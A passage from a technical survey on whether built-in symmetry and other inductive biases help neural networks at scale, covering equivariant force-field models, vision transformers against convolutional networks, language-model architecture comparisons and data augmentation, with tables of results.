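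This evidence is exploratory because Adly switched to the relative measure after seeing the results. The original plan was to measure how the symmetric network's need for data fell as the group grew, but more lobes also make the task harder. The 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 2.05 if the figures in the table are treated as exact. A second experiment, with new random seeds and a faster training procedure, allowed for variation between runs and gave an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The saving at 12 lobes was twofold in this experiment (1,600 examples against 3,200), compared with 16-fold in the first. The rate also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 at 70% to 0.14 at 85%. A test with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive.

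Even if the symmetric network needs only a kth as many examples, it does about as much total computation as a network without the symmetry, because it processes k rotated copies of each example.

With three to eight lobes, the control, which used the wrong rotations, needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained network, and with 12 lobes it never reached the target. This rules out the explanation that averaging over any set of rotations helps. Adly considers the harm from wrong rotations the most reliable finding and cites an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero, but that interval compares the wrong rotations with the correct ones. Compared with no constraint, the wrong rotations had an exchange rate of −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. The rate is a poor test of harm because it measures how the penalty grows with the number of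 lobes, so a constant fourfold penalty would give a rate of zero. The counts in the table are better evidence, although they come from only five runs each.

The control could still learn because its rotations do not form a group, so averaging over them weakens the correct pattern without erasing it. In the three-lobe case, averaging shrinks a three-cycle wave to about 13% of its height. Exact invariance under the wrong group would be worse, because rotating the three-lobe pattern by 60° swaps the yes and no labels everywhere. A network invariant under 60° rotations could therefore never exceed 50% accuracy.

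Adly also trained an unconstrained network on rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation. In the main experiment, the network processed only one copy of each test point and never reached 80% accuracy with three or more lobes. It matched the symmetric network exactly throughout training in the second experiment, where it also averaged over the rotations at test time.

The match is exact because, during training, the augmented network averaged its outputs over all the rotated copies before computing the error, just as the symmetric network does. This procedure does not require the output for any single copy to be right, so the network's poor performance when it saw only one is unsurprising. The experiment did not test ordinary augmentation, which computes a separate error for each copy.

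## Whether built-in symmetry still helps at scale in physics and chemistry

The laws of physics are the same in every direction, yet some prominent networks for molecules have no built-in rotational symmetry. One is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that predicts the 3D structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Its developers trained an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples, as did the developers of a program that generates the possible shapes of a molecule. According to *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), both teams had found no benefit from equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in.

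These choices fit the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) explains Sutton's argument that general methods that can exploit growing computation tend to outperform systems with strong built-in assumptions in the long run. Critics rightly reply that symmetries are facts about the physical world and not rules of thumb, but learning a symmetry from data might still take fewer resources than building it in.

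If the bitter lesson applies here, unconstrained networks should have a larger scaling exponent than symmetric ones, so the symmetric networks' lead should shrink as computation grows. Two studies have measured this. One found that the lead stayed roughly constant, and the other found that it grew.

### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects, each a mesh of triangles, fall and collide. Given the meshes at two time steps, a network had to predict the position of every corner at the next step. They compared a standard transformer with the equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformer, whose features include multivectors, lists of 16 numbers that transform with the scene and can represent points, directions or rotations. The direction of gravity would break the rotational symmetry, so the equivariant network receives it as an input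 that rotates with everything else.

Even the standard transformer has substantial built-in assumptions. Like the other network, it treats the triangles as an unordered set, which gives it permutation symmetry. Both networks also combine their outputs into one shift and one rotation per object, which keeps the objects rigid. The experiment therefore tests only the value of adding symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts.

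With training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the squared error of the standard one at every budget. The fitted curves are

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236,

where C is the number of operations. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the data are consistent with a constant lead. By these formulas, the standard transformer needs about 21 times as much computation to match the equivariant one at the smallest budget and about nine times as much at the largest.

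In practice the advantage may be much smaller, because these are idealised counts of operations. The equivariant network uses many small operations that leave a graphics processor partly idle. In these experiments, training times for two models with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network's lead was much larger on small datasets. But when they randomly rotated and shifted the examples on each pass, the standard transformer did just as well, as long as it made thousands of passes over the data. On the largest dataset, where each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Augmentation therefore let the standard transformer match the equivariant network's data efficiency,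 but not its computational efficiency.

### Forces on atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) conclude in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that symmetry matters more as computation grows. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise obtain from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Each network trained once on each of 34 million molecular structures, which contained about 920 million atoms in total.

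All four networks pass messages between nearby atoms. The unconstrained one receives the atoms' relative positions as plain numbers. The other three have exact rotational symmetry but use different geometric features. EGNN uses vectors. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, but each of its messages can depend on four atoms. eSEN is a faster relative of tensor field networks and uses features up to type 4.

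For each architecture, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks of many sizes and recorded the lowest loss reached with each amount of computation. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Network | Compute exponent | Loss left after tenfold computation | Extra computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 72% | About 130-fold |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 67% | 55-fold |
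| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 56% | 15-fold |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 40% | 6-fold |

Increasing computation tenfold reduces the unconstrained network's loss to 72% of its previous value (10^(−0.142)) and eSEN's to 40% (10^(−0.403)). eSEN's advantage remained when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh accounted for slow operations by measuring training time on identical graphics processors, with exponents of 0.21 for the unconstrained network and 0.45 for eSEN. The gap also remained on a more varied set of four million structures that included metal complexes and biomolecules, where the compute exponents were 0.10 for the unconstrained network and 0.30 for eSEN.

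A plain transformer that received atomic coordinates directly stopped improving almost at once. This was probably due more to the set-up than to a general limit of transformers. Creed and colleagues describe a transformer, trained by another team on the same collection of molecules, whose internal activity partly matched the law of electrostatic attraction even though nobody had built that law in.

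### Symmetry or richer features

Symmetry alone cannot explain the pattern in the table, because three of the four networks are exactly symmetric. EGNN's exponent is only 0.031 above the unconstrained network's, whereas eSEN's is 0.230 above EGNN's. GemNet-OC also beats EGNN, although its features carry no directions.

The table below shows several other ways the networks differ. "Reach" is the greatest distance between atoms that exchange messages, and the last column gives the number of operations per weight needed to process one atom.

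| Network | Layers | Weights in largest version | Atoms per message | Reach | Operations per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 5 | 79 million | 2 | 6 Å | 2.3 |
| EGNN | 12 | 63 million | 2 | 6 Å | 28 |
| GemNet-OC | 4 | 8.3 million | 4 | 10 Å | 35 |
| eSEN | 12 | 3.7 million | 2 | 6 Å | 74 |

Some of these differences result from the architecture. For example, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept the unconstrained network shallow because extra layers made it worse. But they tuned three of the networks themselves and took eSEN's settings from earlier papers. GemNet-OC also has a longer reach, which gives it more information about each atom's surroundings.

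Two versions of eSEN give a cleaner comparison. Raising the highest feature type from 2 to 4 increased the compute exponent from 0.35 to 0.40. Both versions are symmetric, so the gain must come from the finer directional features. These features need a lot of computation before they help, and by the fitted formulas, the simpler version still has the lower loss at 10¹⁷ operations.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over many random rotations of each molecule. Elesedy and Zaidi showed that averaging removes the part of a prediction that violates the symmetry. It barely reduced the loss and did not change the exponent for model size. The unconstrained network had apparently already learned the symmetry fairly well, so most of its disadvantage must have another cause.

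Rotations also remove too few dimensions to explain such a large change in the exponent, as in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's point-cloud example. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that no theory yet explains their result.

### The NequIP comparison and the number of weights

The most striking example of data savings in this field is NequIP, a 2022 force-field network with tensor features. On water and ice, it predicted forces at least as accurately with 133 training configurations as an earlier network did with 133,500. In *Position*, a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, Sargsyan and Hsu (2026) warn that this is the best case, from a single system. The two networks also have different architectures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of equivariance.

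They put more weight on a second experiment, which varied the highest feature type within NequIP while keeping the numbers of weights and features matched. As the amount of data grew, the error fell at the same rate as in other methods when NequIP used only scalars, and faster when it used vectors or higher types. But the scalar version is already invariant under rotation, so, as Sargsyan and Hsu point out, the experiment measures the value of carrying directional information through the network rather than the value of symmetry itself.

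Creed and colleagues object that equivariance usually adds weights to a network. They report that the gain in efficiency often disappears once researchers control for the number of weights, citing a 2024 study by Qu and Krishnapriyan. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the equivariant network is larger. But extra weights do not explain the steeper curve in the NequIP experiment, where the number of weights was matched, or eSEN's lead, since the largest eSEN had about a twentieth as many weights as the largest unconstrained network.

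Matching the number of weights can also bias a comparison the other way. For each weight, eSEN performs about 32 times as many operations as the unconstrained network, so at equal size it uses far more computation. It is fairer to compare networks at equal computation or equal training time, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did.

### Why a symmetry penalty did not change the exponent

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained their unconstrained network with a symmetry penalty, using

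total loss = loss on the original + average loss on five rotated copies.

For each copy, the correct forces rotate with the molecule and the energy stays the same. The penalty therefore works much like data augmentation.

The penalty made the loss fall faster with more data, raising the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.40, but more slowly with more weights, lowering the weight exponent from 0.28 to 0.25. The two changes nearly cancelled, and the compute exponent was 0.147 with the penalty and 0.142 without it.

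The coefficient, however, rose from 0.93 to 1.18, so the loss was about 27% higher for the same amount of computation. This is because the network has to process six versions of each molecule instead of one. With an exponent of 0.142, needing six times the computation per molecule raises the loss at a given compute budget by a factor of 6^0.142, or 1.29. The penalty thus did about as badly as if the network had learned nothing from the five copies. That makes sense when every molecule is new, because the network could have used the same computation on molecules it had never seen.

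Rotated copies are much more useful when data are scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without augmentation, it eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following a power law. With random rotations, its loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.14, the same as in a single pass over the full dataset. Under the same conditions, eSEN had an exponent of 0.38, so its lead over the augmented network kept growing.

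These results cover only one simple penalty. The researchers also tried one based on infinitesimally small rotations, but could not make training stable.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams fitted their results with the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training (triangles in one study, atoms in the other). The amount of computation is proportional to N × D. If one divides each budget between N and D in the best way, the loss falls with a compute exponent of

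αβ / (α + β).

| Network | Model-size exponent α | Training-token exponent β | Resulting compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects, standard | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Colliding objects, equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.276 | 0.311 | 0.146 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.817 | 0.753 | 0.392 |

In both studies, the equivariant network's token exponent is about twice that of the ordinary one. The disagreement comes from the effect of model size. Adding weights reduces the loss faster in eSEN than in the unconstrained network, but more slowly in the equivariant transformer than in the standard one.

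Brehmer and colleagues suggest an explanation specific to their task. A few multivectors can represent objects in free flight, so even a small equivariant network does well. To improve further, the network has to detect collisions precisely, which takes many ordinary features, much as in a standard transformer.

The choice of features may also matter. The 16 numbers of a multivector rotate as four scalars and four vectors, so the equivariant transformer has no features above type 1. Its closest counterpart among the force-field networks is EGNN rather than eSEN, and EGNN's compute exponent was only slightly higher than the unconstrained network's. The study of colliding objects did not measure exponents precisely enough to rule out a difference that small. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if symmetry itself has a modest effect on the exponent and richer geometric features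 have a larger one.

Neither study found that the advantage of built-in symmetry shrinks as computation grows, as the bitter lesson would predict, but both used little computation by current standards. The most either used was 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ that Brehmer and colleagues cite for the largest language models of 2024.

### Small datasets

Gerhartz and colleagues found signs that built-in symmetry helps more when examples are plentiful than when they are scarce, contrary to what one might expect. They compared local canonicalisation with augmentation on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, using the same architecture and training settings for both. Local canonicalisation gave each atom its own axes, which made the network equivariant. Augmentation gave all the atoms in a molecule the same randomly rotated axes, which amounts to training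 on rotated copies.

For both properties tested, the equivariant version's error fell faster than the augmented version's as the training set grew, but with little data the augmented version sometimes had the lower error. Earlier work by the same group found the same pattern with another architecture and dataset. One possible reason for the low-data result is that the equivariant version has to learn how to choose the axes, which may itself take examples.

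This comparison is much better controlled than the one between four force-field architectures, and it also shows a steeper curve for built-in symmetry. However, it covers only one way of building in symmetry, and its dataset is small compared with those in the other two studies.

### What current systems use

Some current systems build in symmetry, others learn it from data, and some do both. *ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) presents a largely standard transformer that generates both molecules and crystals, with state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. The model learns the rotational symmetry of molecules from randomly rotated copies.

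For crystals, the input format supplies the symmetry instead. A crystal repeats a small cell of atoms, and the network receives the lengths of the cell's edges, the angles between them and each atom's position as fractions of the edges. None of these numbers change when the crystal rotates, so Zatom-1 is only partly an example of learning symmetry from data. The team also tried Platom-1, a variant with built-in equivariance to rotations and reflections.

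Force-field models with and without built-in symmetry both do well on benchmarks. Creed and colleagues report that Nequix, an equivariant model with only about 700,000 weights, rivals much larger models on Matbench Discovery, which tests how well models find stable materials. Orb-v3, which is not equivariant, can match equivariant models on properties that depend on the finer shape of the energy surface, while using less computation.

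Such rankings are weak evidence about symmetry because the models also differ in their training data. Creed and colleagues describe a case in which models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or beat models trained on a dataset 250 times as large. Such differences in data could easily hide the effect of an architecture.

Some of the models predict forces directly, as the fast version of Orb-v3 does, while others derive them from the slope of a predicted energy. Direct prediction takes less compute, but the forces may not conserve energy, which can make long simulations unstable. This choice is separate from rotational symmetry, and all four networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study predicted forces directly. If a direct model without equivariance is faster than an equivariant model that derives its forces from energy, only part of the difference is due to dropping the symmetry.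 Equivariant models are also getting faster, as new software libraries combine their many small operations into larger ones that graphics processors handle efficiently.

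## Convolution, attention and plain networks as data grow

In physics and chemistry, the lead of networks with built-in symmetry did not shrink as computation grew. The best-known case of the opposite is image recognition, where the vision transformer, which has a weaker inductive bias, overtook convolutional networks once the training set was large enough.

### What a vision transformer assumes

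A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With 16 × 16 pixel patches, a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 196 tokens. The same trained linear layer turns each patch into a vector. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch vector and passes the sequence to a standard transformer, like those used for text.

As in arithmetic, the position vectors break attention's permutation symmetry. At the start of training they contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout from examples. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that their trained networks had learned it, with similar vectors for nearby patches. Explicitly encoding each patch's row and column brought no further gain.

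A convolutional network builds locality and shift symmetry into every layer. A plain fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, has neither property built in and does not use patches.

Splitting an image into patches builds in a mild form of locality. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) describes transformers that use single pixels as tokens and scale promisingly. Replacing 16 × 16 patches with single pixels multiplies the number of tokens by 256 and the number of token pairs that attention compares by about 65,000.

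### The 2020 experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained networks on three collections of labelled photographs, then trained them further on ImageNet and measured their accuracy there.

| Pretraining images | Transformer, 86 million weights | Transformer, 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (JFT) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

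When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network. With 303 million, the largest transformer reached 88.6% accuracy after 2,500 core-days of training on Google's TPU chips, while the best ResNet reached 87.5% after 9,900. In tests on subsets of the larger collection, one transformer overtook a ResNet of similar speed somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. In a comparison that controlled for computation, the transformers needed two to four times less of it to reach the same accuracy.

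These networks differ in more than convolution, so a cleaner test compared a pure transformer with a hybrid that put a convolutional network in front of a transformer. The hybrid scored 84.9% with about 10²⁰ operations, while the pure transformer scored 84.2% with twice as many. At about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, both scored 87.1%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

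### Useless, harmful or worth a constant factor

The learning-curve formula error = E + A · m⁻ᵅ, where m is the amount of training data, helps to separate three effects an inductive bias can have at scale. The bias is harmful if it raises the floor E or lowers the exponent α, because the network without it then reaches lower error given enough data. It reduces the data needed by a constant factor if it lowers only the coefficient A, so the network without it always needs the same multiple of the data to match it. It is useless at scale if that multiple shrinks to one as data grows.

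A bias that cuts the data needed by a constant factor remains useful as data grows, though the shrinking gap in error can make it look useless. Suppose one network has an error of 1/√m after training on m examples, and another, with a better bias, has an error of 1/√(2m). With 100 examples the errors are 10% and 7.1%, and with 10,000 they are 1% and 0.71%. The gap shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 0.3, but the first network still needs exactly twice as much data to match the second.

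The hybrid's result is consistent with the convolutional bias being useless, or with it helping by a constant factor too small to detect. The ResNets' worse performance looks more like evidence that the bias does harm, but later work undermines that interpretation.

### Better training and larger convolutional networks

Part of the transformer's early weakness on small datasets came from how it was trained. DeiT, a version of the vision transformer with better training settings, reached 81.8% accuracy using ImageNet alone, compared with 77.9% for the original 2020 vision transformer of the same size. Convolutional networks improved too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined known design changes into a purely convolutional network that competed with the leading vision transformers of the time.

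In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, using compute on a scale previously reserved for transformers. They compared the NFNets with published transformers, whose training time they estimated for the same chip.

| Network | Type | Pretraining images | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
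|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison slightly favours the NFNets, which their designers had optimised for this chip. The accuracies are also so close that ImageNet may no longer separate the networks well. Still, the results remove most of the evidence that convolution harms image classification at this scale. They do not show that convolution still reduces the amount of data a network needs, because every network had plenty of data.

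More recent comparisons in vision also find small differences. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects from fragmented outlines 32.5% of the time and vision transformers 31.2%, which is not a significant difference. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how closely networks' internal activity matches responses in the primate brain's visual areas. Networks with weaker biases needed more training data to match the brain equally well, and larger datasets reduced the differences between networks.

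### Starting attention as convolution

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, turned convolution into a soft constraint on a transformer. In 10 of the network's 12 layers, each attention head weights the patches by

(1 − g) · content + g · position,

where the content term is ordinary attention and the position term depends only on where one patch lies relative to another. At the start of training, each of nine heads concentrates its position term on a different patch in a 3 × 3 block, so together they imitate a convolutional filter. The gate g starts at about 0.73. Training can lower it or spread the position term over a wider area.

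They trained this network and DeiT on subsets of ImageNet, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the total amount of training the same.

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 65,000 images) | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT's lead over DeiT falls from 13 percentage points to 1.5 as the training set grows, but its advantage in the amount of data needed shrinks much less. ConViT does as well with 5% of the images as DeiT does with 10%, so it needs about half as many. Interpolating between the rows suggests that it would need about 70% of the images to match DeiT's result on all of them. The benefit of the bias therefore declines slowly. ConViT was also somewhat larger here, with 27 million weights against DeiT's 22 million.

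A second experiment used versions of equal size and removed parts of the design.

| Version | 10% of ImageNet | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 47.8% | 79.1% |
| Position term, no gate or convolutional start | 54.6% | 81.6% |
| Full ConViT | 59.7% | 82.2% |
| Convolutional start, attention then frozen | 54.3% | 78.6% |

Letting attention depend on relative position accounts for over half the gain on the small dataset and most of it on the full one. Initialising the attention as convolution matters mainly when data are scarce. Freezing the attention turns that starting point into a fixed constraint, and the frozen version does better than ordinary attention on 10% of the data but slightly worse on all of it. This is what one would expect if the bias becomes harmful as data grow, although freezing also leaves fewer weights to train.

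After training on all of ImageNet, the gates had fallen to almost zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in the first five layers still relied on position. Ordinary vision transformers also became more local early in training, so they learn part of this bias from the images.

### Plain networks

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested how far data can make up for the lack of any bias towards images. They pretrained plain networks on about 12 million images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The largest network had 124 million weights and took about 100 hours to train on one graphics card.

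| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no pretraining | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Plain, pretrained | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Plain, pretrained, averaged over 100 crops | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet18, no pretraining | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

A plain network can overtake a small convolutional ResNet on CIFAR-10, but only with 12 million extra images, while the ResNet used 50,000 in total. Even then, the plain network stays far behind on ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre. Averaging predictions over crops of each image helps most on ImageNet, which suggests the network has trouble locating the object.

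Besides the extra data, data augmentation helped by supplying some of the bias that the architecture lacked. Without random crops, flips and blends of images during pretraining, a smaller plain network scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 instead of 91.5%.

The plain networks' error fell as a power law in computation, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.35 depending on the task. With a hundred times as much computation, the best approach was to use about 20 times as many images and five times as many weights. For language transformers, the usual advice is to increase both tenfold. Plain networks thus need more data to make up for the missing bias. Bachmann and colleagues did not reach a scale at which plain networks might catch up with modern convolutional ones.

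### Rankings that change with size in language

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 language models on the same web text for the same number of steps. They compared the standard transformer with ten alternatives, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion weights. The table shows the loss on unseen text (lower is better) for four designs. The Evolved Transformer mixes convolution with attention in a pattern found by automated search. Light convolution replaces attention with small filters, and the mixture of softmaxes changes only how a transformer computes its output probabilities.

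| Size (standard transformer's weights) | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Light convolution | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| Small (60 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Base (223 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| Large (738 million) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.45 |

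The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the standard Transformer at the smallest size and behind it at the largest. Light convolution is behind by 0.03 at the smallest size and 0.26 at the largest, so a test on tiny models would not have shown most of its disadvantage.

Tay and colleagues summarise scaling by the slope of a line fitted to performance against computation. The standard transformer has the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.32 for light convolution and 0.25 for Performer, which approximates attention with less computation. A model with a lower slope can still perform better. The mixture of softmaxes has a slope of 0.43, partly because it had less room to improve, but its loss is lower than the standard transformer's at every size.

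A design can also do harm that the loss doesn't show. The largest MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with fixed learned weights, and the Large standard transformer both had a loss of 1.61. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the Mixer scored 58.9 on the SuperGLUE benchmark and the transformer 78.3. Light convolution's SuperGLUE score fell from 65.6 at the Large size to 64.1 at XL. Tay and colleagues attribute such failures to tasks that require relating separate pieces of text, which small filters do poorly. These results are better evidence of harm than anything in the image experiments, though all the models shared one training recipe, which may have suited some designs better than others.

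### Recurrent layers and the constant factor

The main alternatives to pure transformers in language are now hybrids, which replace some attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size memory token by token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with a hybrid in which three of every four layers are recurrent, using the same data and training settings at seven sizes, up to about a billion weights. Like the studies of molecules and colliding objects, they fitted a loss formula with one term for the number of weights (A / N^α) and one for the number of training tokens (B / D^β).

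The data exponents were 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid, too close to tell apart. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference means that the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce the data term to the same level. Results were roughly similar in a larger comparison, between models with seven billion weights. The hybrid matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

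This is the clearest case for a constant factor, but Merrill and colleagues assumed equal exponents to get it, and their data do not rule out a modest difference. *Complex KDA* (2026) shows how loose such estimates can be, with a range of 0.23 to 0.48 for a transformer's data exponent. It also found that the lead of recurrent and hybrid models shrank when small models were trained on far more text than usual, but the fitted exponents did not clearly reflect this.

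Merrill and colleagues attribute the hybrid's gain to what it can represent rather than to what it excludes. Their theory resembles the one that derives power laws from many separate situations, but it uses skills instead of situations. In their theory, an architecture that can represent more skills compactly needs fewer examples of them, which lowers B but leaves the exponent unchanged.

### A bias that changes the exponent

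The choice of architecture can also change the exponent of a scaling law, not only the constant factor. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) built an artificial language in which convolution doubles the exponent. A hidden symbol expands into two others, each of these into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives a sentence of 16 tokens. Every symbol has m possible expansions, and the same rules apply at every position within a level. To predict the last token, the network has to work out the hidden symbols from tokens that tend to occur together.

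For each further level of the tree, a transformer needs about m² times as much data, while a convolutional network whose filters line up with the tree needs only m times as much. The rules are easiest to detect close to the last token, where correlations are strongest, and weight sharing lets the convolutional network apply them at every other position at once. With 16 symbols and m = 4, the theory predicts exponents of 0.5 for the transformer and 1 for the convolutional network, and the training runs matched these values. Ten times the data therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable loss about threefold and the convolutional network's tenfold.

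A locally connected network, which does not share weights, matched the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Most of the convolutional network's later advantage must therefore come from weight sharing. Convolution has no such advantage in Tay and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because real sentences do not all share one fixed tree.

A network's bias can also make it fail on a task that looks easy. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) placed two classes of points on concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space and added noise in all other directions. A plain network with one hidden layer learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, rarely did so when the orientation was random. If one axis of the plane lay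 along a direction to which the ResNet barely responds, it fitted the noise instead.

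## How data augmentation teaches a symmetry

Data augmentation trains a network on transformed copies of its examples, with the labels adjusted to match. It gave Bachmann and colleagues' plain networks part of the inductive bias they lacked. Augmentation works with any architecture, but the network has to learn the symmetry from the copies and may learn it only approximately.

### The augmented loss

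The designer first chooses a set of transformations and works out what each one does to the right answer. Turning a photograph of a cat leaves the label alone, whereas turning a molecule also turns the forces on its atoms. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe the usual training procedure. Each step takes a small batch of examples, applies a random transformation to each, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the results. Over many steps, this minimises the augmented loss

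(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ L(θ; gxᵢ, gyᵢ),

where L is the loss on one example and the inner sum runs over all transformations g in the group. For an infinite group, an integral replaces the inner sum.

Chen and colleagues prove that this averaging lowers variance when the data have the symmetry, meaning that all versions of an example are equally likely. Suppose a network with fixed weights has a loss of 2 on x and 4 on −x, and the two inputs are equally common. The expected loss is 3. A training set with only one of these inputs gives an estimate of 2 or 4, but the average over both versions is always 3. Training therefore depends less on which versions are in the dataset. If some versions are rarer than others, the average is biased, and augmentation helps only when the drop in variance outweighs the bias.

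*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the expected error in linear regression. For the ring of six pixels, with 17 examples and noise of variance σ², the expected error beyond the noise is 0.6σ² when the symmetry is not used. Averaging the predictions over all turns after training lowers it to 0.1σ², and full augmentation during training lowers it to about 0.07σ². In this linear case, full augmentation gives the same result as building the symmetry in. Nobody has proved this for ordinary nonlinear networks.

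With squared error, the augmented loss contains its own penalty for breaking the symmetry. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, split it into two parts:

augmented loss = error of the averaged prediction + variance of the predictions across versions.

Suppose the right answer is 5 and the network predicts 4 for one version of an input and 8 for the other. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Of this, 1 is the squared error of the average prediction, 6, and 4 is the variance of the two predictions. Adly's training procedure averaged the outputs before computing the error, so its loss included only the first part.

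### Single networks and ensembles

The variance term covers only the training examples and their transformed copies, so a network trained on rotated digits may give the same answer for every rotation of a digit but different answers for different rotations of a car.

Averaging the outputs of many such networks brings the result closer to exact equivariance. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that the average over all possible starting weights and random training choices is exactly equivariant, on every input and at every stage of training. Gerken and Kessel had earlier proved this for infinitely wide networks.

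Suppose the answer should be the same for x and −x. In a fully connected network without biases, reversing the sign of the first layer's weights has the same effect as reversing the sign of the input. Consider two networks that start with opposite first-layer weights but are otherwise identical. Full augmentation trains each network on both x and −x, so their first-layer weights stay opposite and their other weights stay identical throughout training. One network's output for x therefore always equals the other's for −x. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, both starting points are equally likely. The average output over all starting points is then the same for x and −x, even for inputs unlike any in the training set.

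The general theorem has two main conditions. Transforming the starting weights must not change how likely they are, and transforming any weights the architecture allows must give weights it also allows. A convolutional filter that covers an asymmetric patch of pixels violates the second condition for rotations. The activation functions must also commute with the transformations. The theorem holds even before training, so it does not guarantee that the average is accurate.

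The paper tested this with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits with random quarter turns. With symmetric filters, the ensemble gave the same prediction as for the original image on an average of 3.97 of a test digit's four orientations. The average was 3.89 on CIFAR-10 photographs, which the networks had never seen. With asymmetric filters and ordinary starting weights, the averages were 3.91 on digits and 3.66 on photographs. Even the ensemble with symmetric filters was not perfectly invariant, because the theorem applies to an infinite ensemble.

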